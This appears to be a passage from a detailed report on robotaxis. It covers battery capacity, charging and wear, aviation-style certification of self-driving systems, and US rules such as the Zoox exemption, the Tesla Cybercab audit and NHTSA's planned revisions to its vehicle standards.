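| Waymo Ojai, 1 kW | 76 or 93 | 63 | 20 | 1.1 or 0.9 |
| Lucid Lunar, 1 kW | 55 | 28–31 | 20 | 0.9 |
| Lucid Lunar, 500 W | 55 | 28–31 | 10 | 0.7 |
| Tesla Cybercab, 250 W | 48 | 28 | 5 | 0.7 |

The Bolt would have needed about 38 per cent more battery capacity to finish the shift on one charge. At the recent rate of improvement in energy density, it would take nearly seven years to fit that capacity into a battery of the same weight. Lucid's two-seat Lunar would finish the shift with a smaller battery than the Bolt's because it needs less energy for both driving and computing.

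Lucid describes the Lunar as still in the concept phase, with a target of 5.5 to 6 miles per kilowatt-hour, compared with 3 to 4 for most electric cars in the United States (Kothari, *Lucid Is Working On A Tesla Cybercab Competitor*). But the Cybercab shows that such a design is possible. InsideEVs' *Full Tesla Cybercab Specs* lists a 48 kWh battery and a weight of 3,113 pounds (1,412 kilograms), the lowest of any electric car on the American market. Both cars save energy partly by having only two seats, so a family of four would need two of them.

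The figure for the Ojai's driving energy comes from a comparison that Lucid made to promote its own cars, which Electrek reported in *Lucid takes aim at the Tesla Cybercab with Lunar*. Lucid lists the van at 2.7 miles per kilowatt-hour and the Jaguar at 2.5. These figures probably leave out the self-driving system, since Lucid lists the Ioniq 5 at 3.4, far above the official rating of Motional's robotaxi version. In slow city traffic, the van may use less energy for driving than Lucid's figure implies.

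### Alternatives to denser cells

Cutting the self-driving system's power draw saves far more energy than switching to a denser battery of the same capacity. Raising the energy density of a 60 kWh pack from 150 to 200 Wh/kg would make it 100 kilograms lighter, which would save about 1.2 kWh over a 20-hour shift covering 274 kilometres. Meeting the industry's 500-watt target for the system's power draw would save 10 kWh over the same shift.

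Lower drag helps mainly on fast roads, though it can also reduce the cost of the battery. Lucid's planned Cosmos SUV is designed to travel 300 miles on 69 kWh. Lucid estimates that offering the same range in a comparable model would cost other American carmakers $500 more and Chinese carmakers $2,000 more.

Fast charging reduces the time an operator loses to recharging cars with small batteries. BYD introduced one-megawatt (1,000-kilowatt) charging for passenger cars in 2025, and the IEA reports that the newest systems can deliver nearly a full charge in under ten minutes. Fewer than 5 per cent of the electric cars on the road in 2025 could use even a 250-kilowatt charger. A taxi company can choose cars that can, but it also needs a strong grid connection, because ten cars charging at one megawatt each would draw 10 megawatts in total.

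An efficient car needs less charging power to add range quickly. Lucid wants the Lunar to gain 200 miles of range in 15 minutes, which means adding 33 to 36 kWh at an average of 130 to 145 kW. The larger Lucid Gravity gains about the same range in 12 minutes, but at 3.6 miles per kWh it needs about 56 kWh, at an average of nearly 280 kW.

A taxi that charges between busy periods may not need a fast charger. If it is idle for four hours a night, it can take on 60 kWh at 15 kW, only slightly more power than a powerful home charger delivers. But a car that works 23 hours a day, as Kay Stepper envisages, has only one hour left for charging, cleaning and maintenance. If half of that hour is available for charging, replacing 80 kWh requires an average of 160 kW.

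Another option is to swap the empty battery for a full one, as the carmaker Nio does at stations in China in roughly five minutes, but the operator has to buy spare packs. Suppose 100 taxis each swap once in a 20-hour day and a pack takes two hours to recharge. Five packs an hour arrive at the station, so ten are charging at any time. Ten spare 60 kWh packs would cost about $62,000, or $620 per taxi, not counting the machinery. Swapping lets the operator charge the packs more gently, but every car has to accept the same pack, and swapping saves little time compared with ten-minute charging.

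### Battery wear

A robotaxi wears out its battery much faster than a private car. The Ojai in the table would use 83 kWh a day, which is about 325 full cycles a year with the larger battery. A private car that uses 7 kWh a day from a 60 kWh battery goes through about 43 cycles a year.

Laboratory figures collected by the website ChargeCostLab suggest that nickel-rich cells last 1,000 to 2,500 full cycles before they fall to about 80 per cent of their original capacity, and LFP cells 3,000 to 6,000. At the Ojai's rate of cycling, a nickel-rich battery would reach that point in three to eight years and an LFP battery in nine to 18. These estimates are rough because batteries also age when idle, and heat and very fast charging can shorten their lives.

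The self-driving system causes about a quarter of this wear, because it uses 20 of the 83 kWh. If a pack costs $104 per kilowatt-hour and the operator replaces it at 80 per cent capacity, the system's share of the wear costs $0.83 to $2.08 a day for nickel-rich cells and $0.35 to $0.69 for LFP. Both are less than the $3 a day that the electricity costs.

In *Automation is no barrier to light vehicle electrification*, Mohan and colleagues found only a small effect on battery life, but they simulated a car that drove 50 miles a day, charged and then sat parked until morning. Their typical car lost 5,500 miles of battery life, which is nearly four months of driving at that rate, or about a month for a taxi that drives 170 miles a day.

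Battery wear gives taxi operators a reason to choose LFP batteries, which are less energy-dense and add some weight but are cheaper and last longer. A solid-state battery would have to last as long as LFP as well as store more energy, and it is likely to be expensive at first.

### Private cars and long-haul trucks

For private cars, the limit set by energy density is the cost of a larger battery, which is fairly small. On a four-hour motorway trip, a 1-kilowatt system uses 4 kWh, which would take about 27 kilograms of extra battery at 150 Wh/kg. The preprint by Mohan and colleagues cites a survey in which buyers were willing to pay $100 for each extra mile of range, so it values a 30-mile loss at $3,000. In the Model 3 they simulated, about 8 kWh of battery would restore those 30 miles, at a cost of roughly $800 at 2026 prices. If the larger battery fits, adding it would therefore cost less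 than the lost range is worth to the buyer.

Energy density could be a hard limit for an electric truck that has to cover long distances without charging. A truck that uses 1.2 kWh per kilometre would need 2,160 kWh to drive 1,800 kilometres, or 20 hours at 90 km/h. At 150 Wh/kg, a battery that size would weigh about 14 tonnes. American federal law generally limits a loaded truck to 80,000 pounds, or about 36 tonnes, so the battery would displace much of the cargo. The battery would also cost about $450,000 at $207 per kilowatt-hour, BloombergNEF's average for electric buses and commercial vehicles outside China.

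The self-driving system hardly contributes to this problem. A 1-kilowatt system adds less than 1 per cent to the 108 kilowatts needed to move the truck. However, automation does make charging more disruptive. A truck with a human driver can charge during the driver's required breaks, while a driverless truck has to charge when it could otherwise be moving cargo.

With chargers along the route, today's batteries can power even long-haul trucks, though cost still limits their use. A truck that stops every 500 kilometres needs a 600 kWh battery, which weighs about 4 tonnes and takes roughly 40 minutes to recharge on a one-megawatt charger. Battery demand from electric trucks more than doubled in 2025, and the IEA reports that one in four trucks sold in China that year was electric. On a route with no chargers, the operator can fit the self-driving system to a diesel truck.

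## How are aircraft certified, and would the same process suit cars?

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new airliner before any airline can carry passengers in it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does the same in the European Union. No major car market applies the full aviation process to cars today. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, while Europe approves car designs before sale through a lighter process than it uses for aircraft.

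### From application to certificate

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides certification into seven phases, which overlap with the design and construction of the aircraft. The manufacturer first applies and briefs the FAA on the design, and the FAA appoints a project manager and decides how many staff the project needs.

The FAA and the manufacturer then settle the "certification basis", the list of rules this aircraft has to meet. If it has a feature the existing rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The agency can also grant exemptions, or accept a design that differs from the one the rules describe if it is as safe.

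Next the manufacturer drafts certification plans, which set out how it will show that the aircraft meets each rule, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation (the "means of compliance"). The FAA reviews these plans in advance, so any disagreement about what counts as proof should come up before the manufacturer spends years collecting the wrong evidence.

While the company prepares its factory, the FAA audits the quality system. It inspects the prototypes to check that they match the design, examines the engineering data and oversees the official flight tests. If everything complies, it issues a type certificate, which approves the design. A separate production certificate lets the company build copies. The holder can then get an airworthiness certificate for each new aircraft without proving the design again, according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*.

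The FAA's *Original Design Approval Process* also requires a supplemental or amended type certificate for any later major change to the design.

Certifying an aircraft typically takes three to five years, according to the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA regulates vehicle safety on American roads and studied the FAA's methods as a possible model. The Boeing 787 Dreamliner took eight years and about 200,000 hours of FAA staff time, or roughly 14 people working full time throughout. The FAA keeps most projects shorter by delegating part of the checking to approved experts whom the manufacturer employs, as the law has allowed since 1958.

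### The one-in-a-billion target

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on airliner safety analysis, limits how often a failure may happen according to how much harm it would do.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
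| Hazardous | Death or serious injury of a small number of passengers | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure goes back to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic "failure conditions", meaning dangerous states such as the loss of all flight controls, and gave each an equal share:

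1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

No single failure in an aircraft may cause a catastrophic failure condition, so designers use redundancy. If each of two independent computers fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. This figure holds only if nothing can disable both at once, so the FAA expects manufacturers to look for common causes, including design errors. Common causes would be a serious problem for a self-driving car, because two computers running the same neural network could both mistake a truck for open sky.

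A calculated probability below one in a billion does not satisfy the rule if experience shows that the failure can happen.

### What the target would mean on the road

American roads had an average of 1.106 deaths per 100 million miles from 2010 to 2014, according to Thierer and Watney (2016), in *Comment on the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*. (The rate was somewhat higher in the early 2020s.) At an assumed average speed of 30 miles an hour, that is

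1.106 ÷ 100,000,000 × 30 = 0.00000033 deaths per hour,

or one death in about 3 million hours of driving. One in a billion is about 330 times lower, but it would be wrong to conclude that aviation rules would require cars to be 330 times safer. The road figure counts every death from every cause, while the aviation figure covers one failure condition. An aircraft with 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, would suffer a catastrophic failure every 10 million hours. That is only about three times rarer than a road death, and one such failure could kill everybody on board. The FAA warns that its figures are not accident-rate goals.

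Aviation's severity categories also don't fit cars well. Most fatal car crashes kill one person, and a fault that killed a single passenger could count as "hazardous" under those categories, with a limit of one in 10 million hours.

On the other hand, a fleet of cars spends far more total time in use. The FAA also defines a permissible catastrophic failure in words, as one that nobody expects to happen during the whole life of all aircraft of that type. A thousand airliners flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years accumulate 75 million hours, so a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per hour would probably never occur. A million private cars driven an hour a day for 15 years accumulate about 5.5 billion hours, and the same failure would occur five or six times. To make it as unlikely over the life of the car fleet, a regulator would have to set a limit about 70 times stricter.

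### Why neural networks don't fit

Aviation regulators examine how developers wrote and checked their software, because nobody can test software long enough to show directly that it fails less than once in a billion hours, which is 114,000 years. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. It is strictest for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

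One requirement for an airliner might be that its engines must not go into reverse thrust in flight. Engineers break this down into detailed requirements, for example that the software may allow reverse thrust only if sensors detect that the wheels are bearing weight and turning. Programmers write code for each detailed requirement and record the link between them. An inspector can then trace any line of code back to its requirement, and any requirement forward to its code and tests. Code that isn't linked to a requirement must be justified or removed. At the strictest level, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The two wheel conditions need three tests, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true.

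A neural network could pass much of this inspection without anyone learning whether it drives safely. The code that runs it is mostly repeated multiplication and addition, and a few images may be enough to run every line. The driving behaviour comes from the parameters, about 10 billion of them in Tesla's latest software, and no single parameter implements a requirement such as stopping for a child. Engineers also train a network because they can't write the detailed requirements themselves, such as exactly which patterns of pixels make up a child.

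The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* acknowledges that existing software practices do not cover the part of a system that is learned from data. The agency's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance."

A simpler, conventionally written program could supervise the network as it drives and brake when it detects danger. This could work for enforcing a limit on speed or steering angle. But to brake for a child, the program would have to recognise the child, and would probably need its own neural network to do so.

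### Aviation's new approach to machine learning

In August 2024 the FAA released its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which treats systems that gain their abilities by learning as a new challenge. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting and so could become less safe after approval (*FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, Military & Aerospace Electronics). A self-driving car that runs the same trained network until its next update uses learned AI, which is easier to certify. The FAA intends to reuse existing regulation as far as possible (FAA slides, 2024).

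EASA has gone further towards actual rules. It issued detailed guidance on machine learning in 2024, and in November 2025 it published its first regulatory proposal on AI, described in Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation. Developers would have to show that a system works reliably within a declared set of operating conditions. In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA adds that they must control how they collect, select and label their training data and show that it is representative, much as programmers must now justify their code.

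But the proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, which EASA calls Levels 1 and 2 (different from SAE's levels for cars). A robotaxi has no pilot or driver to work with, so carmakers can't borrow a finished aviation method for certifying a neural network that drives alone. DO-178C, applied as written, would be a hard limit for such a network, because no amount of money would produce the missing links between requirements and parameters. Rules based on data and performance might only add cost, if regulators can agree on how much evidence is enough.

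### The proposal to approve cars before sale

NHTSA raised the idea of approval before sale in its 2016 policy but did not commit to it. Under the full version, no company could make or sell a highly automated car until the agency had assessed the car's safety. NHTSA would test prototypes against the existing standards and, at first, use engineering judgment for abilities that no standard covered. It warned that manufacturers might find such judgments hard to predict. The change would require a new law and a large increase in the agency's resources.

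A hybrid version would keep self-certification for everything the standards already cover and require approval only for the rest. Similarly, the US regulator of hazardous materials leaves most shipments to self-certification but requires its own approval for explosives.

In *When Rubber Meets the Road*, Mathews (2020) argued for approval modelled on the FAA's, which he thought could protect the public without constraining innovation. Reiferson (2023), in *Steering Towards Safety*, explains that this proposal was also a hybrid, in which regulators would approve the automated driving system (ADS) and the hardware critical to it, and carmakers would certify everything else. Mathews expected official approval to make people more willing to ride and prevent accidents like the 2018 death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car.

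The legal scholar Amin Yacoub also called for federal review. *Designing a Regulatory Check on Autonomous Vehicles* (The Regulatory Review, 2023) cites in support nearly 400 crashes reported in under a year, six of them fatal. Those cars had driver assistance, though, so the crashes are weak evidence about cars that drive themselves.

Opponents answered NHTSA within weeks. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and two allied groups objected that approval could take years and that serious breaches of the standards were rare under self-certification (R Street Institute's *Self-driving car makers shouldn’t have to ask NHTSA ‘mother, may I?’*). American Action Forum's *Autonomous Vehicle Developers Should Be Encouraged To Search For Safety* (2016) argued that recalls and the threat of lawsuits already gave companies strong reasons to be careful, and that cars become safer through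 experience on the road.

### Would delay cost lives?

Thierer and Watney, of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, tried to estimate the harm. They projected how quickly self-driving cars would replace human drivers, then assumed a slower rate and calculated how many more people would die.

| Slowdown in deployment | Extra deaths | Years until full adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15,500 | 31 |
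| 10% | 34,600 | 33 |
| 25% | 112,400 | 40 |

The logic is sound if self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers. If they eventually cover 95 per cent of miles and are ten times safer, as the model assumes, they would prevent about 30,000 deaths a year, based on the 35,092 American road deaths of 2015. Delaying the whole rollout by a year would then lead to about 30,000 more deaths in total, most of them decades later.

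The inputs are much weaker than the logic. Thierer and Watney chose the slowdown percentages as scenarios and did not estimate how much delay approval would cause. They also assumed that the cars would be twice as safe as human drivers from the start. Their evidence was that Teslas had travelled 222 million miles on Autopilot with one American death, but the drivers were supposed to be watching the road. At the average US death rate, human drivers would have had about 2.5 deaths over that distance, with about a 30 per cent chance of one or none. They acknowledge that the sample is too small to be reliable.

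Delaying deployment would save lives if the early cars were more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo wants 20,000 robotaxis by the end of 2027, which would drive about 1.2 billion miles a year at 170 miles a day each. Human drivers would cause about 14 deaths over that distance at the average US rate. Cars twice as safe would prevent seven deaths a year, while cars half as safe would cause 14 more. This estimate leaves out any crashes that approval would prevent.

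It also puts the start of deployment in 2017 and its completion 30 years later. The United States never required approval before sale, yet it had only about 6,000 robotaxis in October 2026. Something else was limiting deployment, and an approval process running at the same time might have added little delay.

Accidents can also delay deployment. China suspended its authorisation for robotaxis for months after the failures in Wuhan. Reiferson criticises Thierer and Watney for ignoring public confidence, and cites a 2017 survey in which 56 per cent of American adults said they would not ride in a driverless car. But he also rejects Mathews' plan, because the automated driving system would be the slowest part to approve. He prefers to keep self-certification and have companies report their test results to NHTSA before launch.

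### How long would approval take?

FAA certification takes three to five years, but much of the work happens while engineers are still designing the aircraft, so not all of that time adds delay. American Action Forum estimates that an airliner takes about eight years to develop, including one year for flight testing and certification. Cars take two to four years to develop. A self-driving company also spends years testing before it carries passengers, and could collect much of the evidence for approval during that time. The delay would be longest for a company that had finished its car before the regulator decided what evidence to require.

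Owens (2025) blames slow type approval for holding back self-driving cars in many countries, but adds that developers would benefit from knowing the requirements in advance. Chinese companies need government authorisation to operate, yet they had more robotaxis than American companies in October 2026, which suggests that requiring permission need not keep fleets small.

Between 1985 and 2016, the US producer price index rose 167 per cent for civilian aircraft and 43 per cent for cars. Thierer and Watney attribute part of the difference to the FAA's process. The index tracks the prices producers charge, so higher profits in an industry with few competitors could also raise it, but Thierer and Watney treat it as a measure of production costs.

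### Staff, models and updates

Carmakers launch new models every year. The FAA told NHTSA that it deals with only a few manufacturers and rarely has to approve an entirely new airliner. For mass-market products such as small drones, which come in many models from many makers, the FAA uses a lighter process. Its June 2016 rule let small drones fly without airworthiness certification.

This objection is stronger against approving whole cars than against approving driving systems. One company can install the same ADS in several models, so a regulator following Mathews' plan would have far fewer designs to review. If it reviewed 50 designs at once, and each needed as much attention as the Dreamliner, it would need about 700 full-time staff, who would cost $140 million a year at $200,000 each. Hiring that many qualified engineers would be difficult, but the cost is small compared with the $5 billion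 that Waymo has borrowed to expand.

Software updates are harder to accommodate. When programmers change conventional aircraft software, they can use the recorded links between requirements, code and tests to find which requirements the change affects and which tests to repeat. Retraining a neural network can alter all its parameters at once, and an update that improves its handling of cyclists might make it worse at junctions. Reviewing each version from the beginning would delay urgent safety fixes, but allowing every version without review would make the original approval almost meaningless within a year or two.

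A regulator could instead approve the company's procedure for testing updates and then check samples of its work. NHTSA suggested in 2016 that simulation might show how an update affects a car. Such a test could run overnight, but it would catch only problems that the simulator reproduces.

### Does certification make flying safe?

American aviation had 0.07 deaths per billion passenger miles between 2000 and 2009, about a hundredth of the rate for people in cars and light trucks, according to research by the economist Ian Savage reported by The Verge. Part of that advantage comes from speed. If aircraft average 450 miles an hour and cars 30, the hundredfold difference per mile shrinks to about sevenfold per hour.

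Certification is only part of the reason air travel is safe. Airlines also have professional pilots, air traffic control and strict maintenance, and independent investigators study every serious accident. A self-driving car certified the same way as an airliner would still share the road with drunk drivers and children on bicycles.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how certification can fail. The FAA approved it in 2017 as a modification of a design from the 1960s. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down if a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty sensor readings activated the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. American regulators then grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

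A rule against catastrophic single failures already existed, but Boeing had not classified this failure as catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. Boeing also made the software much more powerful during development, and some of the FAA staff responsible did not know. The FAA had delegated much of the assessment to Boeing employees.

The case is a poor argument for self-certification, which leaves even more of the judgment to the manufacturer, although opponents of approval before sale can cite it as proof that a certificate does not guarantee safety. It bears more directly on delegation, which is also how the FAA keeps most approvals to three to five years. Congress responded in 2020 with a law on aircraft certification, and in 2024 the FAA issued guidance telling manufacturers to document how systems can fail and how quickly pilots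 would have to respond. A car regulator that relied on company experts would need enough engineers of its own to challenge such assumptions and to notice when an update made them outdated.

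## What do today's vehicle rules allow?

In the United States, a company can sell a self-driving car without federal approval of how it drives, as long as the vehicle meets the same safety standards as an ordinary car. A car with no brake pedal or mirrors conflicts with some of those standards, so it needs an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. The European Union, Britain and China want officials to approve the driving system first, and the EU also limits most fully automated models to 1,500 new registrations each per year.

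### Self-certification

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) are numbered rules for brakes, lamps, crash protection and other equipment. NHTSA writes them, and carmakers must certify that their vehicles comply before selling them (Xinhua, *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification*, 2026). A carmaker usually runs the tests itself and attaches a label to each car certifying compliance. NHTSA later buys and tests a sample of cars. It can order a recall if a vehicle doesn't meet a standard or has a dangerous defect.

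No current standard tests how a computer drives. FMVSS 135, for example, limits how far a car may travel after the driver presses the brake pedal, but it doesn't cover the decision to brake. Human drivers licensed by the states used to make that decision.

Waymo's current cars therefore need no federal permission. They still have steering wheels, pedals and mirrors, so they can meet the standards in much the same way as the cars they are based on. Unlike makers of certified aircraft, Waymo can also change its driving software overnight without asking its regulator, NHTSA.

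NHTSA mostly acts after something has gone wrong. A 2021 order requires companies to report serious crashes to it. Waymo recently recalled thousands of cars because some had driven through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A software recall costs far less than replacing parts, since the company can often send the fix over a mobile connection.

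### Cars without pedals

Zoox, a company owned by Amazon, builds a robotaxi with no manual controls, in which four passengers sit facing one another. It lacks the brake pedal that FMVSS 135 requires. Zoox asked NHTSA to exempt it from parts of eight standards, listed in the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026). The standards cover windscreen defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, glazing and occupant protection. Several of them protect a driver's view of the road, which matters little in a car without a driver.

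US vehicle standards do not require a steering wheel and only refer to one indirectly, according to NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, so leaving it out is less of a problem than headlines suggest. A week before he said this, Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026) reported that the agency would consider ending a requirement for one.

A company can avoid this difficulty by fitting controls that nobody will use. If they added $1,000 to the price of a car, equipping the 20,000 robotaxis that Waymo wants by the end of 2027 would cost $20 million, or 0.4 per cent of the $5 billion it has borrowed. The controls also take up space, and a passenger might interfere with them, but a taxi company can accept these drawbacks as well as the expense.

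General Motors made that choice with Cruise. In 2022 it applied for permission to sell the Origin, a robotaxi without manual controls. It shelved the vehicle in 2024, before NHTSA had decided, and planned to use a new version of the Chevrolet Bolt instead. It cited regulatory uncertainty and the Bolt's lower cost.

### The Part 555 exemption

Part 555 of the federal vehicle regulations lets NHTSA temporarily exempt vehicles that do not meet every standard. A company must show that compliance would cause it serious financial hardship, that it wants to try out a new safety feature, that the exemption would help it develop a low-emission vehicle, or that the standards would stop it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies. Zoox used the last of these four grounds. NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest.

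An exemption on any ground except hardship lasts up to two years and covers no more than 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months. NHTSA can renew it.

Zoox applied for an exemption on August 22, 2025, and NHTSA granted it on July 30, 2026, just over 11 months later. That is much faster than the three to five years an aircraft typically takes. The exemption runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028, according to NHTSA's notice (2026).

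The approval covers up to 2,500 cars a year for two years, or 5,000 in total, which is more than Waymo's whole fleet today. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announces "up to 2,500 vehicles annually for two years," which matches Zoox's request for 2,500 in each 12-month period. News reports disagree about the limit, and ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) gives it as 2,500 over two years.

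Over a longer period, the cap would hold Zoox back. Amazon hopes to build as many as 10,000 robotaxis a year at its Californian plant, four times the number NHTSA allows. If NHTSA kept renewing the exemption and each car lasted five years, Zoox's fleet would stop growing at 12,500. The cap also makes each car more expensive, because the cost of designing it and equipping a factory is spread over fewer cars. A development cost of $500 million, for example, comes to $100,000 per car for 5,000 cars but $5,000 per car for 100,000.

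Other companies can also apply for exemptions, so the cap does not limit the total number of robotaxis in the country. When NHTSA approved Zoox's application, it was also reviewing one from Robomart for a low-speed vehicle. The libertarian magazine Reason still worries that the first company with a commercial exemption will shape the rules for its rivals, because NHTSA has said that its oversight will evolve as Zoox's technology advances. NHTSA told the magazine that its new standards would be "technology neutral".

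### What Zoox has to do in return

Zoox now faces much closer federal supervision of its driving than Waymo does. NHTSA controls where and how the exempted cars operate through "Operational Authorizations", which it can widen as the technology improves. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a summary by an American law firm, lists the main conditions:

- Zoox must have trained remote assistants available at all times.
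- The cars may not operate in bad weather or carry children under eight without a companion.
- Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases.
- It must report every month on events such as lane departures and traffic citations, and hand over data and video after crashes.
- NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the authorisation, and Zoox must be able to stop every car if the agency finds an imminent danger.

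Zoox faces these conditions because its vehicles lack required controls, not because of evidence that they drive worse than Waymo's. If Zoox had kept a brake pedal and everything else the standards require, it would not have needed the exemption or accepted its conditions. NHTSA would need grounds beyond self-driving itself to impose the same conditions on Waymo.

Most of the conditions raise costs or reduce revenue. Remote staff need wages even when no car needs help, and a taxi that cannot operate in heavy rain earns nothing until the rain stops. NHTSA's power to halt the fleet could become a hard limit, because Zoox could not end a suspension by spending more money.

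### The Cybercab

Tesla certified that the Cybercab met every applicable standard instead of applying for an exemption. It began carrying passengers in the car in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation, audit query AQ26002, the same day.

NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which opened the audit, estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected, far more than the "small number" then working in Austin. The vehicles have no permanently attached brake pedal, accelerator, steering wheel or mirrors. NHTSA wants to know what data Tesla relied on to certify them, and how far the certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards did not apply.

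Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, points out that self-certification is the normal procedure. The dispute is about whether a company can certify a car that lacks controls the standards specify. Tesla could argue that a rule about a driver's pedal does not apply to a car without a driver. But NHTSA has proposed removing the pedal requirement for such cars, which suggests that the requirement currently applies to them, though the proposal may only be meant to clarify the rule.

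NHTSA has allowed Zoox's car, which also lacks manual controls, on the road through exemptions. The first, granted in August 2025, covered demonstrations, and Zoox used it to offer free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco. In March 2026 NHTSA said that all of Zoox's purpose-built vehicles on American roads were operating under an exemption (Ashraf, *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road*, 2026). But Zoox waited nearly a year after the first exemption for federal permission to charge for rides.

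Tesla might also end up applying for an exemption. In July, NHTSA announced a rule that lets it exempt already-built cars, which could cover the first 1,000 Cybercabs. The yearly cap would then restrict a car that Tesla designed for mass production. If NHTSA instead ordered a recall, Tesla might have to pay to add pedals and mirrors, which it left out partly to save money.

Tesla had until October 30 to answer NHTSA's questions, after a 30-day extension. No outcome had emerged by December 3, according to IT之家's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026). By then, Tesla had started Cybercab rides in Dallas and planned to open in Miami on December 10, so the audit has not yet limited deployment.

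### Rewriting the standards

NHTSA is changing its standards so that cars designed never to have a human driver do not need a driver's equipment. It began work on eight sets of changes in the year to September 2026, according to Xinhua. In June it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for these cars, which Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes as part of a wider effort to ease regulation. The cars would still have to meet the braking performance requirements. The rules would stay the same for all other cars, including private cars that can drive themselves but also have a steering wheel.

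| Standard | What NHTSA is changing | Status | Did Zoox need an exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | Gear shifting | Proposed | No |
| 103 and 104 | Windscreen defrosting and wiping | Proposed | Yes |
| 108 | Lamps | Proposed in October | Yes |
| 110 | Tyre information labels | Proposed | No |
| 135 | Brakes | Proposed in June | Yes |
| 111 | Mirrors and rear-view displays | Planned | Yes |
| 201 and 208 | Sun visors and warning labels | Planned | Yes |
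| 101 and 126 | Controls, displays and stability control | Planned | No |
| 205 | Glazing | Not on NHTSA's July list | Yes |

The October proposal would also allow, but not require, carmakers to fit cyan lamps that show a car is driving itself. The lamps could help in an emergency, because a firefighter who finds an empty driver's seat after a crash needs to know whether to look for a missing driver (Dow, 2026, *NHTSA proposes cyan lights for robotaxis, following Mercedes/China*). The proposal would also let the car operate its own indicators and hazard lights.

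None of these proposals is law yet, so the existing standards apply until NHTSA finishes the rules. Morrison recently said the final rules should come soon. Even if NHTSA adopted the proposed changes to all six standards, a car like Zoox's would still conflict with rules on mirrors, sun visors, labels and glazing. NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may become unnecessary when the whole programme is complete, in which case the cap would no longer matter for this kind of car.

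### A federal test of driving

NHTSA is also working on its first standard for how an automated driving system (ADS) behaves on the road. In July it announced a three-year, $5 million programme with an industry consortium linked to SAE, the body that defined the levels of automation. The programme, A2SCEND (ASCEND in some reports), will test self-driving cars in traffic situations with many moving vehicles and pedestrians. NHTSA has already tried out intersection tests with several unnamed companies.

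American law requires safety standards to be objective. Morrison wants a manufacturer to be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. That is easier with a measurement such as stopping distance than with a judgment about careful driving. An official might think a car approached a group of schoolchildren too fast, but a standard has to define how fast is too fast, and under what conditions. The more exactly NHTSA defines each test, the easier it is for a company to train its software for the test and neglect slightly different situations.

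Morrison hopes to complete the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. That is ambitious, because a three-year programme starting in the second half of 2026 will run until the second half of 2029. NHTSA had planned only to ask for public comments in October 2026, a step that comes before proposing a rule.

NHTSA told Reason that developers would be able to certify their own compliance with the new standard, as carmakers do now, so they would not need approval before sale. The standard would mainly add testing costs for a company whose cars already drive well, but a company could not sell a system that failed to meet it.

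### Congress and the cap

Only Congress can raise the 2,500-vehicle limit, because it is set by statute. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised the limit in steps to 100,000 vehicles a year for each manufacturer, but the Senate never passed it. More recent efforts in Congress to update the federal rules have apparently stalled, according to Baker Donelson.

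The BUILD 250 Act, a House committee's draft of a wider transport law, would require makers of self-driving commercial vehicles, such as trucks, to document that the vehicles are at least as safe as comparable ones with human drivers. Robotaxis with normal controls face no such federal check on driving. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins in early January 2027 will lapse.

NHTSA may revise its standards and so remove the need for a higher exemption cap before Congress agrees on one. A company could then build any number of cars that meet the revised standards. Congress's decision on the cap would still matter for designs the new rules don't cover, since these would again need exemptions.

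### State permits

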